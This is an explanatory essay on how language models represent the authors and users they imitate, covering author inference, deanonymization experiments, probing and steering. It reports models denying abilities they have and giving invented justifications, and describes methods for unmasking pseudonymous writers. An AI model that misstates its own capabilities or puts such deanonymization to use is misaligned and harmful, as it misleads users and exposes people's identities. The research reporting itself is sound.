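# How closely language models internally model the specific people they imitate

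## What it would mean for a model to model a person

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it by particular people. The trained model can often predict something about who wrote a text, and it can produce prose or survey answers meant to match a particular person's. A good imitation does not by itself show what the model has learned about that person.

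Suppose a researcher gives a model a long interview with a 64-year-old retired nurse in Ohio and asks it to answer a survey as she would. The nurse ticked "agree" for the statement that the government should spend more on public hospitals, and the model gives the same answer.

The model could produce that answer from surface statistics, which are patterns in wording, punctuation and topic that it can match without modeling how the person thinks. "Agree" may be the usual reply to items about hospitals in the training text, or the interview may contain a sentence worded much like the item.

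It could also rest on shared dimensions, such as age, party or extraversion, with the nurse represented by her position on each. If most retired nurses favour hospital spending, a model that placed her correctly by age and occupation would get the item right without distinguishing her from other retired nurses. Stated traits can strongly affect such simulations. In the experiments of *Personas Are Not People* (2026), the appeal ratings of simulated people were close to 2, 3 and 4 for distrust, neutrality and trust, whatever the theme.

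Or the answer could rest on stable information about the individual that her demographic group doesn't imply, and that a model could use to predict her responses in new situations. Perhaps the nurse spent thirty years watching new money go to administration, but makes an exception for hospitals because her own ward was always short of beds. A model that had extracted this from the interview would also predict that she opposes a general rise in school budgets, even if most people in her demographic group support one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona similarly. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the way their behaviour responds to each situation stays constant.

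The three sources form a scale, and one correct answer isn't enough to place a model on it. The upper boundary is also blurry, because many people can share a position on three dimensions, while a position on three hundred may fit only one person. It matters whether the model's information about a person goes beyond what her group would have supplied, and whether it still helps predict her answers when the questions change.

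### Why predicting words rewards inferring the author

Ordinary training on next-word prediction rewards a model for working out who wrote a text only indirectly, when this improves its predictions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. A plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

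Older and simpler models already predicted text better when they had information about its author. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) found that knowing a scientific paper's author helped to predict its words when the model had seen little of the paper, because the author's identity gave a better first guess at the content. *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) combined general representations of words with ones fitted to each writer, which cut perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 4.7 percent. The gain was modest, probably because grammar and subject determine most words regardless of who is writing.

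The reasoning has a compact form:

p(next word | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) × p(next word | a, context)

The left side is the probability of a given next word after the text so far. On the right, p(a | context) is the probability that author *a* wrote that text, and p(next word | a, context) is the probability that this author would continue with that word. The sum runs over all possible authors and weights each one's probability of continuing with that word by the probability that they wrote the text.

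Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind current models, to predict them.

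Suppose, for illustration, that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. If an article opens with five statements from set A, a B-type author cannot have written it, and an O-type author would produce such an opening only once in 32 articles. The probability that the author is A-type is therefore 32/33, or about 97 percent. The probability that the sixth statement also comes from set A is slightly higher, about 98.5 percent, because even an O-type author would pick from set A half the time.

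The trained network behaved much as the formula predicts. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author and the rest only with an O-type author. A linear predictor identified the author type of new articles with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89 percent of the time. Andreas claims more generally that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

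The experiment is good evidence that next-word training alone can produce an internal variable for the kind of author, and that this variable affects the model's output. It provides no evidence about modeling individuals, because any two A-type authors in the toy world are identical. On the scale above, it reaches shared dimensions and cannot go further. Andreas is also cautious about real models, in which the surveyed experiments found only limited aspects of belief or intention, each useful for a specific task.

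The formula doesn't require a model to store a separate entry for each person. It describes only the output, which many mechanisms could produce. *R²A* (2026) writes the imitation of a persona as an equation of the same form, with one term for selecting the persona and one for acting it out, and notes that the two need not be separate modules. Separate entries would also take up a lot of the model's capacity. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that five independent hidden processes generated together. Tracking every combination of hidden states would have taken 242 dimensions, and tracking each process separately would have taken 10. The networks ended up using about 11. Even when the researchers added noise that made the compact scheme lose predictive information, the networks adopted that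 scheme first and used more dimensions only later in training.

These networks are very different from a commercial chatbot. But if the tendency carries over, a model would first learn to describe authors as combinations of separate traits. It would learn what is peculiar to one person's combination late, and only where doing so improved prediction enough.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a current version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. Pre-training, the first phase of next-word prediction, teaches a model to simulate many personas based on real people, fictional figures and AI systems. They argue that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama, and continuing a forum thread requires a model of its participants. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant that users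 talk to, and each training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. That would explain why a model trained to write insecure code sometimes expresses a wish to harm people, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious.

The remark about Obama is an argument about what accurate prediction requires. The internal evidence from Marks and colleagues is about traits and character types, such as sycophancy, sarcasm or a helpful professional manner, so it is evidence for shared dimensions. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains.

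In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task, which the Assistant prefers, and a harmful one. Although the model was completing the user's words, it gave the result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same model before its later training usually gave the two results roughly even odds. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced the model's prediction of someone else's text, and the same could happen when a chatbot answers a survey as the nurse.

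### How information about a person reaches a model

The training data may contain millions of words by and about a senator or a novelist, and a name in the prompt may be enough for the model to draw on that text. The data probably contains very little by or about the nurse.

Information specific to her has to come from the prompt. An interview, a profile or a set of old messages, given as context, shifts p(a | context) in the formula but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The shift can be large even when the prompt contains no relevant facts. Andreas describes an experiment on questions that people often answer wrongly online, in which a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20 percent.

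Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of texts, stores the information in the weights. Some methods are mixtures. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on tasks in which each text came with its author's earlier writing. These models did better than models with standard fine-tuning. *Personality Latents* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and optimises a short list of numbers for each person, using only that person's writing.

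How a model arrives at a person's view affects how one should interpret its success. A model that gives a senator's view on hospitals may be repeating a published speech, and one that gives the nurse's view may have copied a line from the interview.

### Activations, probes and steering

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone which of these has happened, so they also look inside the model. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, and they change with every word. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, so anything it has inferred about the nurse from her interview must pass through the activations to affect its answer.

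A probe is a simple predictor that reads a property from activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Researchers fit a probe on texts for which they know the property, such as the writer's age, and test it on other texts. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied a linear probe to a transformer trained on sequences from a source with three hidden states. From the 64 activations at each position, the probe recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three states. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities went with which texts, the probe found nothing. Next-word training can thus produce a running estimate of a hidden cause, and p(a | context) is an estimate of that kind. But a probe can find information that the model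 never uses, and its score means little without a floor, which is the accuracy that the wording of the input alone would give.

Steering tests for use. In a common version, researchers average the activations from two contrasting sets of texts, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is running. If the output changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with personas such as narcissism and moral nihilism. They treat examples in the prompt as evidence for a persona and steering as a change in its prior probability, so that the two add up:

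log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *b* is the starting odds. The other letters are fitted constants, and α makes each further example count for less. The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. But steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some other models.

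A more targeted intervention can change what a model represents about one agent without changing what it represents about another. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the joint behaviour of interacting artificial agents and found a separate representation of each agent's state. Replacing one agent's representation with one from a different sequence closed about 98 percent of the gap between the unedited prediction and the ideal prediction for the new state. Such edits worked poorly for some of the processes they tried, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment in a large pretrained model.

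### Evidence that would separate the three levels

One test is to run the survey twice, once with the nurse's interview and once with only her age, sex, occupation and party. If the interview doesn't improve the model's answers, shared dimensions are enough to explain them. Studies of digital twins, language models that receive data about a real person and answer as that person would, use this comparison. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) applies a similar idea to single words, measuring how much each word's probability changes when the personal information is missing from the prompt. Even if the interview helps, it may only have given the model a phrase to copy or a better estimate of an ordinary trait.

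Testing a model in a new domain removes some of that ambiguity. If it has modelled the nurse from only her remarks on health care, it should also be able to predict something about her views on school budgets, or how she would settle a quarrel between neighbours. Copying her wording will help little there. Style is a less reliable guide than it may appear, because what looks like personal style may partly reflect the subject being discussed. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), separating an author's own patterns from those of the shared language does not automatically remove dependence on the domain.

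The remaining test is whether a person-specific representation causally affects the model's predictions. In *Personality Latents*, a linear probe could find a direction for each axis of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme, but these axes were not the main source of variation between the lists of numbers for different people. The main source could be person-specific structure or merely habits of phrasing. Steering along a trait such as narcissism would not show which, because the trait is a dimension that people share. It would be more persuasive to find a representation that forms when the model reads this nurse's interview but not when it reads one from another retired nurse of the same age and party. Removing that representation should spoil the model's predictions of this nurse's views on school budgets as well as hospitals.

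## Working out who wrote a text

The first step in imitating an author is to estimate who the author is. This estimate is the p(a | context) term in the formula for next-word prediction. Researchers call this step author inference, and some users of language models call it truesight. A model may identify the author by name, but for someone like the nurse, it can probably infer only a description, such as an American woman in her sixties who has worked in health care.

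### Informal tests in 2026

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television comedy into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who the author was. Claude named Piper. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the application essay.

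A chatbot could identify the writer by reading the user's name from the account. To prevent this, Piper had switched off the memory feature and used incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and Piper got it again through the API, the interface programmers use to query a model directly. Anthropic's coding tool did have access to account details in an early version of the tests for *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). It quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written.

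Other writers tried the same thing. Jeff Kaufman reports in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each named him as the author of three unpublished passages, including a 55-word passage about a family holiday. None of them recognised him in four college application drafts from 2003. Megan McArdle, a *Washington Post* columnist quoted by FlowingData, found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy.

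These are all prolific authors. Patrick Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, described a harder case. Stevens has a small online following, and the test passage explained a move in jiu-jitsu, which Stevens had hardly mentioned online. Stevens cleared the custom instructions and changed the account name to "Unknown Visitor". In a separate chat, Stevens asked Claude what it knew about the user, and it answered that it knew nothing. When given the passage, it named Stevens. The two answers are compatible, because nothing in an empty chat points to Stevens. But Claude also tended to insist, wrongly, that it couldn't identify an author from a text.

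Stevens later reported that Claude's success rate had dropped from about 90 percent to about 15 percent in a day, with what seemed to be the same set-up, and several readers could not reproduce the result at all. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version, refused more often and never named Stevens in follow-up tests. Users of Claude Fable 5, released after that, reported that it could describe their work when given only their name. One writer said it listed 24 of their posts by exact title. Recalling someone's work from their name is a different task from recognizing who wrote a text, though the two turn out to be closely related.

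### What 125 words can do

It may seem implausible that so short a passage could single out one writer. The arithmetic is less demanding than it looks. Evidence of this kind is convenient to measure in nats, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable a text is under one author than under another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each word favours the true author over a typical rival by 0.05 nats on average, which makes it about 5 percent more probable. Over 125 words that adds up to 6.25 nats:

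final odds = starting odds × e^(0.05 × 125) ≈ starting odds × 518

If the topic has already narrowed the field to 500 equally likely candidates, the true author's odds start at 1 to 499. The passage multiplies those odds by 518, which makes them 518 to 499, or roughly even. Among a million equally likely candidates, the same passage gives the true author a chance of about 1 in 1,900. Reaching even odds among a million would take about 276 words, if each word added the same amount of evidence on average.

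Weak evidence from style can therefore be enough once the subject has ruled out most candidates, and a draft that is plainly the start of a political column rules out nearly everybody. Real text is more complicated than the example because words are not independent pieces of evidence. A second mention of jiu-jitsu adds little to the first. The candidates are also not equally likely at the start. A model trained on a great deal of Piper's writing and none of her friends' will presumably assign Piper a higher probability before it processes any of the text.

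Claude's mistakes are consistent with this. Piper gave it messages that a close friend with little public writing had posted in a channel on the chat service Discord. Claude wrongly guessed two other people in the channel, one of them Piper. It also attributed another friend's writing to a third. Piper suggests that people pick up habits of style from their subculture. If so, Claude identified the right social circle and then chose a member whose writing it had seen. Identifying the circle requires only shared dimensions, and it will often also produce the right name when the writer is the best-known member of a small circle.

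### Tests with error rates

Anecdotes like these come disproportionately from people for whom the trick worked. Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test in November 2026. They gave each model a single text with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and asked it to name the author. The largest set contained 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One researcher, a former programme chair of the conference, ran this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

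Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 38 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 22 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Memorised reviews can't explain these results. On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the correct username 31 percent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 79 percent in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13 percent in one about anthropology.

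Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 27 percent of the public texts. It rarely declined to give a name, so most of its answers named the wrong person. Its stated confidence helps separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25 percent or more, and 87 percent of those were right. Someone who acted on all of them would still blame the wrong writer about one time in eight. Only 0.3 percent of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for DeepSeek.

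Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the forum over the previous year, and 2 percent of those by users with none. For stories, it named the right person every time when the writer had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4 percent of the time when the writer had no profile there.

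The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they gave the models names and asked them to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. For Opus 5.5, the rating was a better predictor of whether it could identify a Reddit user than the user's activity was. This suggests that recognising a writer draws on much the same stored knowledge as recalling facts about them.

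Extra reasoning helped most with accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar. Its accuracy on 19 such Reddit accounts rose from about 8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to roughly 40 percent at the highest. On very familiar accounts, it was right about 90 percent of the time at every setting. A failed attempt, or a denial like the one Stevens received, is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable information about a writer. The interface also matters, since Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API.

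### Style or subject matter

Stevens called the jiu-jitsu test purely stylometric, meaning it relied only on measurable habits of writing. That is hard to establish from one passage. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark that its author has not yet built, lists the less interesting explanations a test should exclude: the text may state the answer, names or places may reveal it, the formatting may be distinctive, or the model may be matching against memorised text. It suggests masking names, shuffling sentences and paraphrasing, then measuring how far accuracy falls.

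In one of two experiments, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new research papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named at least one of the paper's authors for 12 percent of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53 percent. When it saw the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded for 76 percent. The rise from 53 to 76 percent does not measure the effect of style alone, because the question also changed and a full paper contains more subject matter as well as more style.

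In a paraphrasing experiment, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text to hide the author's style while keeping its meaning, and Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author. Accuracy fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent on private peer reviews by six volunteers, from 17 to 10 percent on Reddit comments, and, for Opus 5.5, only from 35 to 31 percent on research papers. Wording therefore seems to provide much of the evidence in reviews but little in papers, where the content is enough. The rewriting may have left some traces of style, in which case these results understate how much style contributes.

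The models' own explanations do not establish how they identified an author. Claude justified one correct guess to Piper by claiming that effective altruists, members of a movement for evidence-based charity, famously love the film she had reviewed. She thought this was untrue. In the larger study, a second model with web search found outside support for 96 percent of the 5,414 checkable claims in explanations for ICML reviews, but a claim can be true of a reviewer without having led the model to the name.

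### Inferring traits instead of names

A model has barely seen most people's writing, so the realistic question is what it can tell about them. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The researchers gave it about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012 and asked for the author's gender, education, ethnicity, age group and sexual orientation. They compared its accuracy with a baseline based only on how common each answer was.

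| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

For the last row, guessing "straight" nearly every time would have been much more accurate than the model, because most of the authors were straight. The gender result is more robust. In a separate check, removing profiles that contained words such as those naming the author's sex lowered accuracy only from 90 to 88 percent. Accuracy was still 80 percent on student essays about set topics, and the model could not have seen those essays in training.

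Staab and colleagues had done similar work on Reddit posts in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They compared the models' inferences with those of human investigators and found that accuracy rose consistently as models got larger. According to *Truesight*, Wen and colleagues later achieved superhuman performance at predicting facts about authors from samples of their writing. All of these results concern where authors fall on dimensions that people share.

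Several traits together can nevertheless identify a writer. According to its explanation, Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* by combining three clues: the reviewer called themselves a wellbeing researcher, gave a specialist reading of a debate about income and happiness, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax.

### Identifying people from facts

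A search engine makes such combinations much more powerful. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers from the summaries. A second model then searched the web for each person and correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent. About 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

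This experiment relied mostly on facts about the person. The searching model worked from a summary of their stated and inferred demographics, career and interests, so it had little chance to recognise their prose. When the researchers applied a similar method to interviews with 33 scientists about their research, it named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct.

Lermen and colleagues also built a version without web search that works on two fixed sets of profiles. One model extracts identifying details, which can include writing style. The system then finds candidates with similar profiles, and a reasoning model compares the closest ones. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its proposed matches were correct, the system linked 45 percent of the Hacker News accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 4.4 percent without the reasoning step. When matching Reddit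 users across different film forums, it found only 2.8 percent of the matches at the same threshold. People presumably reveal less about their careers when they discuss films, and any style captured in the extracted details did not make up for this.

The 67 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. It is also weaker evidence than the ICML result about what models know of individuals, because an investigator can match an employer, a city and a hobby to a web page without any prior knowledge of the person.

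### Recognising a person without being able to predict her

To name an author, a model needs only features that make the text more probable under that author than under anyone else. Suppose the nurse always writes "alot" as one word, puts two spaces after a full stop and ends her letters with "Onwards". A program that counted these three habits could pick her letters out of thousands without any information about her views on hospital spending. So p(a | context) can be close to 1 even when the model's p(next word | a, context) on a new subject is no better than it would be for any retired nurse.

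A model might predict a person's opinions very well but fail to recognise her writing, because she thinks and writes like many other people.

A language model will often have both abilities for a well-documented author, since a model that recognises Piper can also draw on her published opinions. But Opus 5.5 attributed its own imitations to the intended Reddit user for only 45 percent of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments. As with the senator's speech, a language model could also repeat Piper's published opinions without modelling how she forms them.

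## What a model represents about the user it is talking to

A chatbot may adapt its answers to the nurse even if its training text included nothing she wrote. If she asks for exercises for a sore back, a good reply depends on her age, which her messages may reveal. A user model is what a chatbot internally represents about the person it is talking to. The tests of author inference asked a model to name or describe a writer, but a user model would form without being requested, while the chatbot answers a question about something else. The chatbot's replies alone can't establish that it has a user model, since a reply may suit a woman in her sixties only because similar wording in the training text usually came before similar advice.

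### Probes for four attributes

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard looked for an internal representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. Because few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations in which the user had a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They generated between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

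To each conversation they added an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations at its end. They then trained one linear probe per category. Age had four categories, from child to older adult, so it needed four probes, and the category with the highest score became the prediction:

score of category k = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here *h* is the list of activations, *wₖ* is the list of weights for that category and *bₖ* is a constant. On conversations outside the training set, these reading probes were right 98 percent of the time for age, 94 percent for gender, 96 percent for education and 97 percent for socioeconomic status.

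The added sentence makes the user's gender easier for the probe to detect, because a model about to complete that sentence needs the information at that point. The result therefore shows only that the model can infer the attribute when prompted to, not that it does so during a task such as planning a holiday. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues trained a second set, the control probes, on activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. These probes, which they used for steering, were slightly less accurate, at 96, 91, 93 and 95 percent.

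### What steering changed

To steer the model towards category *k*, Chen and colleagues added a multiple of the control probe's weights, *wₖ*, to *h*. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several open-weight chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?*, comparing replies to 120 requests with and without such edits. The edits could produce a very different reply to the same request. As the researchers gradually raised the user's represented socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items.

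Steering affected the replies of every chatbot they tested, and it had the same effect as stating the attribute in the prompt. Their causal argument combines this result with evidence that cues in the conversation change the representation. They measured that change with the probes and by deleting single words from the user's message to see how the prediction changed. If both findings hold, cues may affect the reply by changing the representation.

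When tested on text by real people, probes trained only on role-played conversations predicted the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters with 89.5 percent accuracy.

### How much the wording gives away

A chatbot that plays a teenager will probably mention homework, and a program that counts words could detect that without any model of the user. To set a baseline for the probes, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict the attribute in the conversations from 2024, using only counts of single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters.

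| Attribute | Chance | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The 94 percent result for gender is well above chance but only two points above the result from word counts.

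Garg expresses the comparison as a normalized score:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full conversation. Garg could not estimate it here and set it to 1. For gender this gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

or 0.27 from the unrounded figures. The probe recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that the word counts had left to gain.

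That score is sensitive to the floor and ceiling. If some conversations don't reveal the user's gender and the true ceiling is 0.96, the same probe scores 0.5. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the score. For education, where the probe is about one point worse than the floor, U is −0.24. Because the floor and ceiling are so close, Garg relies on the raw accuracies instead.

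The classifier did about as well when it was given only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. Some of these cues are habits of the chatbot that played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

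Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out. Whatever a chatbot infers about an anonymous user comes from her text, so a cue obvious enough for a word counter is also available to the model. When word counts alone give high accuracy, the test cannot distinguish a user model from cues in the text.

A more informative test would use cues that the classifier could not have learned in training. Suppose the older users in the training conversations all mention pensions or grandchildren, and the nurse mentions only that she first voted in the election between Carter and Reagan. A language model, unlike a word counter, has the background knowledge to estimate her age from that. Garg found a result of this kind for a different property, whether a statement is true. Probes that researchers had trained on comparisons of numbers were right 97 percent of the time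 when tested on Spanish–English translations, while word counts were right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.

The Reddit result comes closest to such a test for users, because real comments differ in style from role-played chats. The word-count baseline for gender fell to 0.76 when only the chatbot changed, so 89.5 percent on Reddit may be well above what word counts would achieve. But Garg's reanalysis covers only the role-played conversations, and Reddit users sometimes state their gender. To find out, someone would need to run the word-count classifier on the same Reddit comments.

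### What steering does and does not prove

Steering is arguably better evidence. It changes the chatbot's recommendations in a way that fits the attribute, which shows that the model's later layers respond to that direction. A word-count baseline can't explain this effect, because the word counter is not part of the chatbot and changing it would not change the recommendations. Garg accepts that the word-count comparison does not test causal use and presents it as a complement to interventions.

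The reply is correct but incomplete. Steering along the wealth direction shows that the model can use information about wealth once it is present in the activations, just as the nurse would presumably get more expensive suggestions if she typed "I am rich". It doesn't show whether her usual messages move the activations far enough along that direction to affect the replies. To test this, researchers would need to remove the direction during ordinary conversations and check whether the replies became less tailored to the user.

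It is also unclear what the direction represents. We would expect higher prices if it meant "this user is wealthy", but also if it meant "luxury goods" or "formal register". Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the analysis has to read subtle cues despite confounding variables. Having the nurse ask for a present for her wealthy brother could separate these interpretations. If the direction represents the user's own wealth, the activation along it should hardly change, even though the suggestions get more expensive.

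Steering experiments are evidence that these chatbots have directions in their activations through which information about a user can affect a reply. They are weaker evidence that those directions normally carry that information, and no evidence that the information is represented only there.

### Reading the model's guess instead of the truth

The probes and the baseline are both scored on whether they predict the attribute the researchers assigned to the user. But a chatbot acts on its own guess about the user, which may be wrong. If it treats a female nurse as a man, a probe output of "male" correctly identifies the model's guess but is scored as an error.

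*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Transluce, defines a model's belief about a user by the model's behaviour. The researchers ask the model a follow-up question whose answer depends on the attribute they are studying, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. A second language model reads several answers and turns them into probabilities.

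The researchers then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in activations instead of words and answers questions about them in plain English. They built its training data from a set of 80 user attributes, such as how often the user exercises. A hidden instruction gave the chatbot a fact about the user, who then asked a question to which that fact was relevant, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept only cases in which the reply reflected the fact, and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's question. Because the question did not mention the fact, the decoder had to find a trace of it in those activations.

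PRISM is a collection of real conversations with users who also filled in a survey about themselves. On these conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's gender correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, at 73 percent, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. We would expect this if the decoder reads the model's inference, including its mistakes. The modest 61 percent also suggests that ordinary chats contain much less information about the user than role-played ones.

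Revealed beliefs can be produced by the request used to elicit them. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female. They found only two requests that worked reasonably well for gender in the smaller model, a mock encyclopedia entry and an obituary. They kept only conversations in which both gave the same result. They found no such requests for the other attributes or for the 70-billion-parameter model.

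Their steering experiments also show why reading and control need separate tests. A decoder that used one middle layer read attributes about as well as one that used every layer, but edits made through it hardly changed the model's behaviour. Edits made through the all-layer decoder usually did. In another test, they changed small groups of neurons linked to a country, such as 14 neurons for France. The model's answers shifted, and so did the decoder's readings, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. Choi and colleagues caution that passing both tests does not guarantee that they have found the model's true representation of the user, which may not even be well defined.

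### Belief self-distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a single compact representation that would work for both reading and control. They used three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 13 user attributes, including gender, continent, income, trust in AI and emotional state. About 27,000 of their 58,000 training texts were real conversations, and the rest were adversarial prompts.

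The method first asks the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation and averages its answers over different wordings and orders of the options. These probabilities are what they call the model's beliefs. A second copy of the model then gets the same questions without the conversation. All it receives about the user is a short vector computed from the first copy's activations:

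v = A h₁  
h₂′ = h₂ + B v

Here *h₁* denotes the activations of the copy that processed the conversation, and *h₂* denotes those of the copy that did not. The matrix A compresses 4,096 numbers to 128, and B writes the result into the second copy. Training adjusts only A and B to bring the second copy's answers as close as possible to the first's. The second copy can get information about this particular user only through *v*.

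Probes recovered the model's guesses almost as well from the 128 numbers as from all 4,096. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had an F1 score of 0.67 with the 128 numbers and 0.70 with all 4,096, compared with 0.32 for random vectors. F1 is an accuracy measure that here weights rare and common categories equally. Random vectors are a much easier baseline to beat than word counts, so this part of the work doesn't answer Garg's objection.

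The steering results are stronger. Holmov and colleagues steered the model with the difference between the average vectors for two categories, such as low and high income, and counted how often its answer about the user changed.

| Model | Distilled vector | Ordinary activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

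The distilled vector has an advantage here because its training rewarded it for changing answers to this kind of question. In examples of freer writing, an edit also changed the hero of a story or a film recommendation. In another test, changing the user's inferred intent altered how often Llama refused a request.

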